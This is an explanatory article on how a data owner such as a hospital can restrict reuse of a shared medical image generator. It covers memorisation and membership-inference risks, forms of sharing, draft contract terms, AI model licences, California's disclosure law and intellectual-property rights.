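# Controlling the reuse of a generative model after it is shared: contracts, usage controls, watermarks and their limits

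## What does a recipient hold once a generator has been shared?

A generative model, or generator, is a machine-learning model that produces new data resembling its training data, such as X-rays, patient records or text. Organisations that cannot share their data sometimes train a generator on it and share the generator instead, usually for a stated purpose. The data owner is the party that controls the data and shares the generator, even if another party holds legal title to the model. The recipient is the party that receives the generator. An ordinary generator has no built-in restriction to the agreed purpose, so owners use contracts, technical restrictions, and hidden marks that help to trace misuse. How well these measures can work depends on what the recipient has, which may be a batch of images, a login, or the model itself.

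### How a generator works

Many medical image generators are generative adversarial networks (GANs). Training a GAN involves two neural networks. The generator network G turns a list of random numbers z into an image G(z). The discriminator D takes an image x and returns a probability that the image is real. Training adjusts D to make the following quantity as large as possible, and G to make it as small as possible:

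E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

The first average runs over real images and the second over random choices of z. G improves as its images become harder to tell from real ones. After training, G runs without D or the training data. Diffusion models, another common family, start from random noise and remove it step by step until an image remains.

Training a model in either family produces weights, the learned numbers that determine which image the model generates for a given input. One X-ray generator discussed below has about 171 million weights. At four bytes each, they take up roughly 700 megabytes, which fits on a USB stick.

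Making an image from the weights is called sampling. The user draws a fresh z and runs the network to get an output. The user can repeat this with no natural limit, and a downloaded generator doesn't need to contact its owner.

Fine-tuning continues training the existing weights on other data, such as scans from a different type of machine. The user then holds altered weights that still contain much of what the original model learned from the owner's patients.

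A user can also build a successor model by sampling a large number of images from the generator and training a new network on them, a process known as distillation. The new network can have a different architecture and need not copy any of the generator's weights. Training requires only the generator's outputs, though the new network can learn only what can be inferred from them.

### Why owners share the model instead of the data

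*medigan* (Osuala, Skorupko and colleagues, 2023) describes a public library of the same name with 21 pretrained generators of medical images. Anyone can download them and produce a hundred images with a few lines of code. Four of them make chest X-rays. Two of these produce small patches showing lung nodules, and the other two produce full radiographs of 1024 by 1024 pixels.

Such a library is useful because privacy rules keep many hospitals from circulating patient images, while a generator passes on the overall pattern of a dataset without the individual scans. GANs are also hard to train, and a laboratory that lacks the hardware or experience can reuse someone else's. The benefits vary across the results that Osuala and colleagues collect. Adding synthetic mammograms to real ones raised a score for detecting breast masses from 0.83 to 0.89 in one test and from 0.83 to 0.85 in two others.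 A lung-disease classifier trained only on synthetic chest X-rays scored 0.878, compared with 0.947 when trained on real ones.

When the library's developers asked, prospective users said they preferred a package they could import into their own code over a web application or a remote service. They also wanted to inspect and adjust the models locally. The library lets them do both, which is convenient for researchers but leaves an owner with very little control.

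In *An evaluation of the replicability of analyses using synthetic health data*, El Emam, Mosquera and colleagues (2024) instead recommend releasing ten synthetic datasets and keeping the model. The number ten has a statistical basis. A synthetic dataset carries chance variation from the generator as well as the ordinary variation between samples, so an analyst who treats it as real data gets confidence intervals that are too narrow. To correct for this, the analyst runs the analysis on m synthetic datasets, averages the estimates, and multiplies the average variance by (k/n + 1/m), where k is the size of each synthetic dataset and n is the size of the real one. When k equals n, the factor is 2 for one dataset and 1.1 for ten. In simulations on three health datasets, using a generator built from decision trees, many of the measures of reliability levelled off at about ten synthetic datasets.

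An analyst who held the generator could make the ten datasets herself. El Emam and colleagues advise against sharing it because attacks on a trained model can reveal information about the people in its training data. They did not measure this added risk. Their privacy test covered only the released datasets, where the risk was low and did not grow with the number released. They also studied tables of patient records and one kind of statistical analysis, so ten datasets may be the wrong number for training an image detector. *Protecting patient privacy in tabular synthetic health data* (Pilgram, Ko and colleagues, 2025) repeats the advice to withhold the generator unless disclosing it is critical, but El Emam is an author of both papers, so this is not an independent second opinion.

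### A hospital, a company and a chest X-ray generator

Suppose a hospital has trained a generator on its chest X-rays. It gives the generator to a company, which may use it to enlarge the training set of one lung-nodule detector, until a fixed date. The company could go beyond that purpose in several ways:

- use the outputs to train or test a different product
- pass the weights on to an affiliate, a customer or the public
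- fine-tune the weights for another disease or another type of scan
- train a successor model on the outputs and treat it as the company's own
- keep the weights, the outputs or anything derived from them after the end date
- probe the generator for information about the hospital's patients

Some of these uses are very similar to what the hospital has allowed. The point of the arrangement is for the company to train a model on the outputs, so a flat ban on training would defeat it. But the company could train the nodule detector on a folder of images and, the following week, use the same folder and computers to train a successor generator.

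### What a generator can reveal about patients

Probing differs from the other kinds of misuse because the patients bear the harm. It relies on two weaknesses, memorisation and membership leakage.

A generator has memorised a training image if it outputs that image or something close to it. Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues (2024), in *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data*, trained a diffusion model on 10,000 X-rays and generated 10,000 synthetic ones. A second network, used to match the two sets, identified 32.6% of the training images as memorised and 54.5% of the synthetic images as copies. Two radiologists each looked at 50 of the suspected copies. One judged only 6 to be exact apart from changes such as rotation or contrast, and the other judged 13. Most of the rest differed in small structures such as vessels.

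How much a generator copies its training images depends heavily on the type of model and how it is trained. Dar and colleagues also trained a GAN on the same X-rays, and the matching test flagged only a few of its images, all false alarms. The radiologists rated the diffusion model's images somewhat higher, however. Flipping and slightly rotating the images during training cut the share of training images that the diffusion model copied to 5.6%, and the share of its outputs that were copies to 7.3%. In a separate check, the test wrongly flagged 5.9% of X-rays not used in training, so much of the 5.6% may be error.

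A patient can be exposed even if a generator reproduces only part of their image. *A Data-Interventional Framework for Auditing Privacy and Fairness in Generative Medical Imaging* (2026) gives the example of someone who knows that a patient once swallowed a ring. That person could search the outputs for a ring and recognise the anatomy around it as the patient's.

Membership inference is a narrower attack that tries to determine whether a particular patient's record was in the training set. The attacker normally has the record already and learns only whether it was included. Even that can reveal something about the patient's health that an insurer might want to know. For example, if the hospital trained its generator on patients under investigation for lung nodules, anyone whose record was included was under investigation for them.

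It is unclear how often this works against image generators. *Overview of the ImageCLEFmedical 2026 GANs task* (Andrei, Constantin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which teams received 10,000 synthetic lung CT images from a GAN and 6,400 real ones, each labelled as used or not used to train the GAN. The teams then had to classify another 2,140 real images in the same way. Every reported entry scored slightly below chance.

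This is fairly reassuring for an owner who releases only the outputs of a GAN, but less so for one who releases the weights, because the teams in that contest did not have them. For another part of the competition, Andrei and colleagues specify an attack that requires the weights. The attacker takes a real scan and searches for the input z whose output is closest to it. If the generator reconstructs its training scans more accurately than other scans, the attacker can use the difference to infer whether a scan was in the training set.

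The competition score is also an average, so it can miss a few badly exposed patients. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, measured how often membership inference succeeded for each patient, using 200 models for each of seven medical datasets. For some patients it succeeded almost every time, even when the overall result was close to guessing. These were diagnostic models, so the finding does not transfer directly to generators, but it does mean that a reassuring average is weak evidence about any one patient.

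For these reasons, synthetic data are not automatically anonymous. Osuala and colleagues report the argument that fully synthetic data fall outside both HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, and the GDPR, the EU's data-protection regulation. Pilgram and colleagues, however, found that official guidance from the United Kingdom, Singapore and South Korea treats synthetic data as non-personal only if the remaining risk of disclosure is very low. None of this guidance specifies exactly how to measure that risk or how low it must be.

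Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues (2026) point out in *Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models* that an output can be personal data under the GDPR without including a name, and that contractual permission does not override the regulation. So if the generator reproduces a patient's scan, the hospital may have a problem even when the company has kept every promise.

### Four forms of sharing

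The hospital could keep the weights and either send a finished set of images or run the generator itself and let the company request images over a network. It could also publish the weights for anyone to download, as the contributors to medigan did.

| Form of sharing | What the company holds | What the hospital still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | A fixed set of images | The weights, the number of images, and which images leave after a check for copies of patients |
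| Hosted access | Whatever images it has requested | The weights, the rate and kind of requests, a log of use, and the date on which access stops |
| Weights under a signed agreement | A complete working copy | Legal claims against a known party |
| Public weights | The same working copy as everyone else | Whatever the public licence allows it to enforce, against users it may be unable to identify |

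An owner loses much more control by sharing a model's weights than by offering hosted access. Tonekaboni and colleagues warn that downloadable weights permit repeated probing, modification and redistribution outside the setting the owner agreed to. They say the same of unrestricted hosted access, so hosting the model helps only if somebody limits its use and monitors the logs. A secure environment, where the company works on machines the hospital controls, can be stricter still because it may also keep the outputs inside.

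*Safeguarding biomedical AI* (Ay, Topaloglu and Zhang, 2026) matches defences to the access an attacker has. Against outsiders who query a running model, it lists caps on the number and rate of queries, which an owner can tighten at any time. For a released model, it lists training with differential privacy, which adds noise to limit the influence of any single record, and restrictions on what the owner publishes. The hospital has to apply both of these before it shares the model.

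Weights shared under a signed agreement are technically the same as public weights. With an agreement, the provider knows who received the weights, and the recipient is bound by the licence's restrictions. This is useful, but it does not stop the recipient from copying the file.

Outputs are a weak point in all four arrangements. Once the company has ordinary image files on its own computers, it can keep them past the end date, use them for another product or train a successor model on them. Withholding the weights slows some of this, particularly if the hospital releases few images, and prevents the company from fine-tuning the original model, but it does not recover images already released.

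### Preventing, deterring, detecting and proving misuse

Some of these measures prevent misuse and others only deter it, a difference people often blur by calling them all "protection". A measure prevents misuse if the company cannot misuse the generator even when it wants to. For example, switching off a hosted generator on the end date prevents further sampling. A contractual penalty leaves the company able to continue but gives it a reason not to, so it deters misuse only to the extent that the company fears getting caught.

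Detection means that the hospital finds out about the reuse. For example, images that another firm is selling might contain a watermark, a hidden signal in the generator's outputs that the hospital can recognise. A watermark may also deter the company, but only if the company knows about it.

Proving misuse requires more than detecting a watermark. The hospital may be quite sure that the images came from its generator and still be unable to show who leaked them, if three companies received the same weights and a former employee kept a copy. It would also have to show that its test rarely reports a match where there is none, and that the use in question fell outside the agreed purpose. A watermark can't establish the purpose, because images used to train the permitted nodule detector carry the same signal as images used to train something else.

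## What can the sharing agreement forbid?

Reusing the generator is misuse only if the agreement or another law forbids it. The hospital can forbid many uses in the agreement, but it has to name each thing it wants to control, not just the weights.

### Signed agreements and public licences

The hospital and the company can negotiate a contract, which research institutions often call a data use agreement or a transfer agreement. Because the hospital knows who is signing, it can name the people who may use the generator, reserve the right to inspect their records and set a deletion date. The hospital can instead post the weights with a public licence, a standard text that anyone who downloads them accepts, at least in theory. It can't name or audit users it doesn't know, so public licences mostly list prohibited uses.

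An ordinary open-source licence is a one-sided grant of permission and needs no signature, as Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) explain in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*. But a ban on certain uses requires a promise from the downloader, and US courts have generally doubted that terms shown only through a link create one.

PhysioNet, a repository of medical research data, falls between the two. Its terms are standard, but it grants access to individual researchers who agree to them. Its licence for credentialed users limits them to lawful scientific research, and in the matching use agreement they promise not to share access with anyone else.

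### A draft agreement for the X-ray generator

The table below puts the hospital's main terms in plain language. In this draft, "Materials" means the weights, every copy or altered version of them, every output, and any generator trained on the outputs. The definition excludes the company's finished nodule detector, which the company would otherwise have to delete on the end date.

| Clause | Draft wording | Misuse it addresses |
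|---|---|---|
| Purpose and field of use | The company may use the Materials only to enlarge the training set of its LN-1 lung-nodule detector for chest X-rays. | Training or testing a different product |
| Named users | Only the people listed in Schedule A may use the Materials. | Informal spread within the company and its affiliates |
| Redistribution | The company shall not give, sell or publish the Materials, or let others use them over a network, except as the subcontractor clause allows. | Passing the generator or its images to an affiliate, a customer or the public |
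| Fine-tuning | The company shall not alter the weights, or merge them with another model's, without the hospital's written consent. | Adapting the generator to another disease or type of scan |
| Outputs | The hospital keeps whatever rights exist in the outputs. The company may use them only for the purpose above. | Selling the images or reusing them later |
| Successor models | The company shall not use outputs to train any model that generates images or other data. | Distilling a replacement generator |
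| Patient privacy | The company shall not try to identify a patient or find out whether a person's scan was in the training data. | Probing the generator |
| Watermark | The company shall not try to remove, weaken or imitate the hospital's watermark. | Hiding where images came from, or falsely blaming someone else |
| Security | The company shall encrypt the weights, keep them on the listed computers and report any suspected leak within 48 hours. | Theft and careless copying |
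| Audit and logs | The company shall log every use and transfer of the Materials and let the hospital's auditor inspect the logs on ten days' notice. | Breaches that would otherwise go unnoticed |
| Subcontractors | Before a subcontractor receives any Materials, the company shall obtain the hospital's consent and the subcontractor's signature on these terms. The hospital may enforce them directly. | Leaks through contractors and cloud services |
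| End date and deletion | On 31 December 2028 the company shall stop using the Materials, delete all copies, including backups, and confirm this in writing. | Keeping the weights, images or derived generators |
| Agreed damages | The company shall pay a stated sum for each unauthorised transfer of the Materials. | Breaches that cause real but hard-to-measure harm |

The purpose clause is the agreement's main limit on reuse, so it needs to be precise. PhysioNet's wording allows almost any lawful research project, whereas the hospital's draft names one product. Even a named product can become unclear, because the company will probably release a second version of the detector. The agreement should state whether that version counts as the same product.

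A total ban on fine-tuning may be too strict if the company needs the synthetic X-rays to resemble those from its customers' machines. The hospital could then allow fine-tuning for that purpose. The altered weights would remain part of the Materials, so the company would still have to delete them at the end.

The watermark clause must also allow for ordinary image processing. Engineers routinely crop, resize and change the contrast of images before training a detector on them, and any of these steps might weaken the watermark. The draft therefore forbids only deliberate attempts to remove it. This protects engineers who are just preparing images, but the hospital would have to show that the company intended to remove the watermark.

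Logs help only if they are accurate, but the company would keep them on its own machines, and an employee who copies the weights to a USB stick is unlikely to record it. An auditor can still compare the logs with other evidence, such as the computing time the company bought, or ask the company to show how it made a product it doesn't list.

Companies often overlook how many outside firms handle their data. PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025) explains that the repository's ban on sharing access covers sending data to an outside AI service, and strongly recommends running models locally. Researchers who use a cloud service must check that the provider does not keep the data, train on them or let staff review them. PhysioNet warns that even a promise of "zero data retention" may not be enough because of logging or caching. By the same reasoning,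 the company in the example would be sharing the hospital's images if it uploaded them to an online labelling tool.

The draft lets the hospital enforce the terms against a subcontractor directly because a duty only to pass them on can leave it unclear whether the hospital may do so. For example, OpenRAIL-M, a widely used public licence for AI models, requires anyone who redistributes a model to include its use restrictions "as an enforceable provision" in the next agreement. The lawyer Kyle Mitchell, in *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, asks who is supposed to enforce that provision. Suppose one group releases a model, a second firm improves it, and a stranger uses the improved version to harass someone. Mitchell could not tell from the text whether the victim or the first group could sue, or whether the second firm had to act at all. He suggests that a stronger licence would require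 each developer to bind its users to the terms, enforce them, and report suspected violations to the developers before it.

Agreed damages help when a loss is hard to value. If a generator leaks, the hospital may have lost patients' trust and control over its data without losing any sales, and it would struggle to put a figure on that harm. Fixing the sum in advance avoids a dispute over the amount, provided a court does not treat the sum as an unlawful penalty.

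### What a clause about "the model" leaves out

A shorter contract might require only that the company use *the model* to train its nodule detector, not share the model, and delete it on the end date. Suppose the company samples 100,000 images from the model in the final week and deletes the weights on time. A month later, it trains a new generator on the images and sells that generator. The company no longer has the model and never shared it. The hospital could argue that the purpose clause implicitly covered the images too, but it could have avoided relying on an implied term by writing this into the contract.

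Fine-tuned weights raise a milder version of the same question, because after enough further training the company could claim that it holds a different model. The definition of Materials is meant to cover both cases by including altered versions of the weights and generators that share none of the original weights.

Health-data bodies have faced a related problem, because they wrote many of their agreements for data before researchers began training models on it. PhysioNet's purpose clause, for instance, refers to "the data". The team behind MIMIC, a family of hospital datasets on PhysioNet that includes chest X-rays, has published guidelines that also cover models. Under these guidelines, researchers should treat any model derived from MIMIC as containing sensitive information and, if they share it, do so on PhysioNet under the same agreement as the source data. A laboratory that trained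 a generator on MIMIC's X-rays and posted it for anyone to download would go against the guidelines.

UK LLC lets researchers analyse linked health and social data inside a secure computing environment. Its policy, last modified in May 2026, does not allow any AI model to leave that environment. UK LLC explained in an earlier version that a model's weights might contain sensitive information about participants. That version covered every type of model and every intended use, so researchers could not take a model out even to test it in a clinic. An export ban enforced through a controlled environment can prevent some misuse that a contract would only deter.

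UK Biobank's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models* sets separate rules for a model's weights and its outputs. UK Biobank expects researchers to describe a model's parameters when they publish. Anything the trained model generates must follow UK Biobank's rules on minimum numbers, which protect participants who might stand out in a very small group. The policy's definition of generative AI would include the hospital's X-ray generator.

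Public licences have a similar gap because developers often borrow them from software. Chae and colleagues propose a version of the Apache 2.0 licence that replaces the software terms "Source", "Object" and "Work" with "Model" and "Output". It would also state whether recipients may use the outputs for distillation or to train other models. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights*, a law firm's guide for companies, warns that some model licences already restrict the use of a model, its outputs or its derivatives to develop a *competing* model. The hospital would want a wider ban, because it might not compete with anyone and a free successor generator could expose its patients just as much as a commercial one.

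### What public licences forbid

Many public licences with use restrictions, including OpenRAIL-M, belong to the Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) family. Meta and Google have written their own terms for their downloadable language models, Llama and Gemma. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) found considerable overlap in what these texts prohibit. The OpenRAIL-M licence from BigScience, a research collaboration, forbids using the model "to defame, disparage or otherwise harass others". The policy for Llama 2 and 3 bans promoting or facilitating "harassment, abuse, threatening, or bullying". Google's policy for Gemma, as it stood in 2025, rules out "content that may harm or promote the harm of individuals or a group".

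In a 2026 paper, Chae and colleagues compared the policy for the later Llama 4 with Gemma's. Both prohibited harmful, unlawful and deceptive uses. A violation could end a user's Llama licence or, under the Gemma terms, lead Google to restrict use of the model.

These restrictions would do little for the hospital, which wants to allow one use and forbid the rest. They list forbidden uses and leave everything else open. If the hospital published the X-ray generator under OpenRAIL-M, the company could train ten other products on the outputs without breaking a restriction such as the ban on harassment. A hospital that copied a licence without reading it closely might even forbid the detector it meant to allow. Chae and colleagues list medical uses among those restricted by the licence for Stable Diffusion, a well-known image generator.

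A research-only licence comes closer to a purpose limit. McDuff and colleagues ran a public tool that let people build a RAIL licence from 10 mandatory restrictions and 15 optional ones. In 14 months, users made 308 licences with it, not counting obvious tests. The research-only version was the most popular. More than half of the licences covered a model, nearly half covered source code, and about half of users customised the restrictions. Many developers seem to want to choose their own limits, although people who seek out a tool for writing restrictions are not a typical sample.

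McDuff and colleagues also examined about 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing them. Only about 650,000 had a licence. Licences with behavioural restrictions covered 12.1%, and open-source licences covered 61.5%. These must be percentages of the licensed models, because 61.5% of 1.7 million is more than 650,000.

In a more recent study, Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. They found that 85.0% had an explicit licence and 61.4% had a permissive open-source one, while only 21.2% referred to an acceptable use policy, a document that lists what users may not do. This study and the earlier one sampled different models and calculated their percentages differently, so comparing them doesn't show that restrictions became more common after 2025. In both, most developers who chose a licence chose one that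 allows use for any purpose.

### Are use restrictions too vague, or too restrictive?

Open-source advocates object to use restrictions on principle. The first of free software's four freedoms is to run a program for any purpose, and the Open Source Initiative's definition forbids licences that discriminate against a field of work. A licence that bans military or commercial use does not meet that definition, even if most people would approve of the ban. The wording of restrictions can also be unclear. Almost any critical news story "may harm" its subject, for example, so a cautious user can't be sure where Google would draw the line. Chae and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that such limits are defensible only if they are clear, predictable and proportionate, and if society broadly agrees that the banned conduct is wrong.

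McDuff and colleagues reply that nobody has to use these clauses, which they present as an option for developers who would otherwise release a powerful model with no conditions, or perhaps not release it. They add that developers have largely settled on a short list of 25 restrictions, often in nearly the same words, which makes the licences easier to compare and search. Shared wording addresses the complaint about confusion better than the one about vagueness, because a vague phrase is still vague when everyone uses it. McDuff and colleagues concede that the tools for checking whether users obey are "severely lacking". Code-scanning software can find a copy of a licensed program, but it may not reveal what someone is using the program for.

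Some developers have been inconsistent about restricting use. Stable Diffusion moved from a restricted licence to an open-source one and back, while the Chinese company DeepSeek put use restrictions on its V3 model and then released R1 under the permissive MIT licence.

The argument about freedom has little force against the hospital as long as it signs a contract with one company and doesn't call the generator open source. It becomes a practical problem if the hospital posts the weights under Apache 2.0 and adds a separate page of restrictions. Apache 2.0 grants broad rights to use, modify and redistribute the work, and Chae and colleagues argue that it leaves no legal room for the extra limits. Alibaba's Qwen models made up 19.2% of the top 500. Most of them used Apache 2.0, but Alibaba also published a separate usage policy that the models' documentation did not mention. The objection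 about vagueness applies to a private contract too, but there the hospital can address it by naming the product, the users and the date.

### Disclosure marks under California law

The parties can choose most of these terms, but California briefly made one compulsory. The state's AI Transparency Act requires providers to put a hidden disclosure in AI-generated images, video and audio. When it took effect on 2 August 2026, it applied to generators with more than a million monthly users. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3* reproduces the Act's original wording, under which a provider that licensed its system had to "require by contract" that the licensee keep the system able to add the disclosure. If the provider learned that a licensee had removed this ability, it had to revoke the licence within 96 hours.

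That duty lasted less than two months, until California enacted an amendment, SB 1000, on 30 September 2026 with immediate effect. A June version, analysed in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026), would have kept mandatory licence terms. The blog post *SB 1000 everyone is a covered provider now* explained critics' objection that open-source licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT are irrevocable, so a developer who had used one could not withdraw it from a user who broke the rules.

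The enacted text, available from CalMatters (2026), no longer requires a contract term about the marks. Instead, the provider must notify the licensee of its legal obligations when it grants the licence. If the provider later knows that an identifiable licensee has modified the system so that it no longer complies, it must end the licensee's permission or send it a notice within 72 hours. A licensee that receives a notice has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it and offering it to others, and to report which it did. If the licensee fails to do either, or to report, the provider must inform the state's Attorney General. The provider does not have to monitor its licensees, so these duties do not apply to modifications it doesn't know about. Each violation carries a civil penalty of $5,000, and each day that a provider is in violation counts separately.

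SB 1000 also removed the million-user threshold (Morrison Foerster, *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements*, 2026). The Act now covers anyone who produces a generator that is publicly accessible in California. A hospital that shares its X-ray generator privately with one company is probably not covered, but a hospital that posts the weights for public download could be, even if few people use them.

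Even where the Act applies, the compulsory mark is a poor substitute for the hospital's own watermark. It identifies the provider, the system and its version, the time of creation and the individual item, but it need not identify the recipient who made the image. The provider must offer the public a free tool for checking the mark. A hospital that wants a secret mark, or a different one for each recipient, must still require it in the sharing agreement.

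The Act may help with copies posted on public sites. From 1 January 2027, a site that offers model weights for download in California must not knowingly make available a generator that lacks the required disclosures (Mayer Brown, 2025). If someone removes the disclosures from the hospital's public generator and uploads the altered copy, the hospital could alert the site, which would then have its own legal reason to take the copy down.

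## Which rights bind people who never signed the agreement?

Suppose an engineer leaves the company with the X-ray generator on a USB stick and joins a start-up, which uses it to build a product. The hospital may be able to sue the company for breaking their agreement. But the start-up never signed anything, and a contract generally binds only those who agreed to it. To stop the start-up, the hospital needs a right it can enforce against anyone who obtains the generator. Copyright, the EU's database right, trade-secret law and data-protection law can all work this way, but the hospital would have to show something different under each.

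### Copyright in the weights and outputs

To claim copyright infringement, the hospital would have to show that a person created an original work, that the hospital owns the copyright, and that the start-up copied a protected part of the work. Software companies often rely on copyright. If someone uses a company's code outside its licence, the company may be able to sue for infringement as well as breach of contract.

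Henderson and Lemley (2025) argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that this probably won't work for AI models in the United States. They start with the outputs. US copyright requires a human author, and the Copyright Office's 2023 guidance compares a typical prompt to "instructions to a commissioned artist", with the machine deciding how to carry them out. The hospital's generator doesn't need a prompt, because it makes each X-ray from random numbers. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements* that the Supreme Court declined to hear *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in March 2026, which left in place the Copyright Office's refusal to register purely AI-generated works.

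Henderson and Lemley make a similar argument about the weights. Developers choose the training data and the method, but an automated process sets the individual numbers. The weights are also functional, since a computer uses them to turn an input into an image, and US copyright does not cover procedures, processes or methods of operation.

The obvious counterexample is object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, because copying it can infringe copyright even though people can't easily read it. Henderson and Lemley reply that object code is a translation of a program that someone wrote, whereas the weights aren't a translation of any human-written text. Copyright may well protect the small program that usually comes with a model to run it, but the start-up could use the hospital's weights with different software.

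The argument seems stronger for outputs than for weights. In most cases where US courts refused to protect functional parts of software, the defendant had copied something like an interface and written the rest independently, whereas the start-up has copied the entire file of weights. Henderson and Lemley recognise this difference but still predict that courts would consider the weights unprotected. As of 2025, they knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce its responsible-use terms. Meta did send copyright takedown notices to sites hosting unofficial copies of its Llama model, but it gave up as the copies spread and people contested the notices.

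The hospital could also try to claim the synthetic X-rays, and perhaps the weights, under a UK rule that protects some computer-generated works with no human author. The rule treats the person who made the arrangements necessary to create the work as its author. It is unclear how this fits with the requirement that a work be original, and the government has consulted on abolishing the rule.

### Does a curated dataset help?

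A hospital may have a stronger copyright claim to its training data than most AI companies have to theirs. US copyright can protect a selection or arrangement that shows a little creativity. Henderson and Lemley doubt that a dataset assembled by automatically scraping and filtering the internet meets that standard, but a hospital's radiologists might choose instructive cases, reject misleading ones and devise their own categories of nodule. A hospital that used every chest X-ray from the past five years would have a much weaker claim.

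Even then, copyright would cover the selection and not the scans in it. Under its manual, the Copyright Office will not register medical images from X-ray machines because they lack human authorship. Some other countries offer broader protection. Germany, for example, has a separate right that protects even unoriginal photographs and may cover X-rays.

The larger problem is that the start-up has the generator, not the dataset. The weights would infringe copyright in the dataset only if they were substantially similar to protected material in it, which Henderson and Lemley think is rare. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides With Thomson Reuters In Battle Over AI Training* (2026) reports that a US appeals court recently held that Ross Intelligence infringed copyright by training its legal research service on material from Westlaw, a rival service. That ruling might help a hospital if someone trained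 a model on its radiologists' written reports without permission, but it is less relevant to someone who only receives a finished model. The court also stressed that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

The hospital could argue instead that the weights contain compressed copies of its scans. Henderson and Lemley doubt that AI companies would argue this about their own data, because copyright owners are using the same argument against them. The hospital doesn't have that conflict, but it would have to admit in court that it had shared copies of its patients' X-rays.

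### Does a generator contain copies of its training data?

Two European courts considered this in November 2025 and reached different results, though on quite different facts.

The first ruling came from the High Court in London, in *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025). Getty, a photo agency, had sued Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. It dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. It still argued that the model's weights, which Stability had imported and distributed, were an "infringing copy" of its photographs.

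The judge agreed with Getty that an infringing copy can be intangible, such as a file in cloud storage, but ruled that the alleged copy must have contained the work at some point. Getty relied on an earlier case about a memory chip that held copyrighted data for a fraction of a second. The judge replied that the chip was an infringing copy only while it held the data, whereas Stable Diffusion's weights had never held Getty's photographs. Stability had copied photographs to train the model, but that did not make the model an infringing copy.

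Both sides had agreed that the weights did not store the photographs, so the judgment leaves open what should happen when a generator has memorised its training data. In case its reading of the law was wrong, the High Court of Justice also found that if the weights had been an infringing copy, downloading them to a computer in the United Kingdom would have counted as importing them, but using the model on a server abroad would not. A hospital with a claim of this kind might therefore be able to stop a UK firm from downloading the generator but not from using it through a foreign website.

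Getty received permission to appeal in December 2025. The judge who granted it said the issue had "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models" (Tobitt, 2025). The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

The second ruling came from a regional court in Munich, a week after the Getty judgment. GEMA, a German music-rights society, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs, which OpenAI's models could reproduce from simple prompts. The court concluded that the models had memorised the lyrics and that the weights therefore contained copies of them. It counted these as copies even though the lyrics existed only as numbers spread across the model, because a user could retrieve them with a prompt. The court also held that Germany's copyright exception for text and data mining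 did not cover such memorisation. OpenAI said it intended to appeal, according to the law firm Mills & Reeve.

The Munich approach would suit the hospital better, provided that the hospital could retrieve its own scans from the generator and that copyright or a similar right protected them. The hospital's chances would depend on how much the generator had memorised. In Dar and colleagues' study, the diffusion model memorised far more than the GAN. A hospital that limited memorisation to protect its patients' privacy would therefore have a weaker copyright claim.

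### The EU database right

The EU gives database makers a separate right that does not require creativity. The hospital would have to show it made a substantial investment in obtaining, checking or presenting the contents of its X-ray collection. It could then object if someone extracted or reused a substantial part of the collection without permission. The right lasts 15 years and belongs only to makers with a sufficient connection to the EU. The United States has no equivalent.

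Some of the hospital's spending might not count, because the EU's Court of Justice held in a 2004 case about horse-racing data that the investment must go into finding, collecting or checking existing material, not into creating the data. An opponent could argue that a hospital creates the data when it takes an X-ray. The cost of sorting, checking and labelling the scans afterwards is a safer basis for a claim. The EU's Data Act may be another obstacle, because it removes the right for certain data from internet-connected products, and an X-ray machine might be such a product.

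Even if the right covers the collection, the start-up has never had access to the collection itself, so the hospital would have to argue that the weights or the synthetic images contain a substantial part of it. Whether they do again depends largely on how much the model memorised.

The generator is unlikely to qualify as a database. The law requires a collection of independent items that someone can access individually, and a single weight means nothing on its own. A labelled folder of synthetic images fits the definition better, but the hospital would have created those images rather than collected them. Getty claimed infringement of its database right but dropped that claim along with its claims about training and outputs, so the High Court did not decide how the right applies to a generator.

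### Trade secrets

Trade-secret law looks more promising because it does not require a human author or a copy of the training data. Under US federal law, the hospital would have to show that the weights are valuable because they are not generally known, and that it took reasonable measures to keep them secret. EU law has a similar test. Tishler (2026) writes in *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* that the weights of leading AI models "comfortably satisfy" the US requirements. The hospital's generator could meet them too, particularly if companies pay to use it.

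Reasonable measures do not have to be perfect. The draft agreement's terms on encryption, named users and logs would count, but the agreement should also state that the weights and outputs are confidential. The hospital must also follow its own rules. If it never checked whether earlier recipients had deleted their copies, the start-up could argue that the hospital hadn't treated the generator as a secret.

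The hospital can share a trade secret with several companies if each has a duty to protect it. But every additional recipient makes a leak more likely, and loose sharing makes it harder for the hospital to show that it took reasonable measures to keep the secret. Publishing the weights ends their secrecy, even if a licence restricts their use. The generators in the medigan library, for example, can't be trade secrets because anyone can download them.

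To win against the start-up, the hospital would also have to show that the start-up knew, or had reason to know, that someone had taken the generator improperly. A firm that receives a hospital's unpublished generator from a new employee should probably ask where it came from. The hospital could send the start-up a letter explaining what happened, which would make it difficult for the start-up to claim afterwards that it didn't know.

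A public leak is a harder case. Tishler considers a firm that builds a product on an openly available model without knowing that someone earlier in the chain had distilled it improperly, and she finds it unclear when such a firm must investigate a model's origins. If the hospital's weights appeared on Hugging Face, a later user might not know they were stolen, and after enough people had downloaded them, the weights might no longer be secret. The hospital should therefore try to have them removed quickly.

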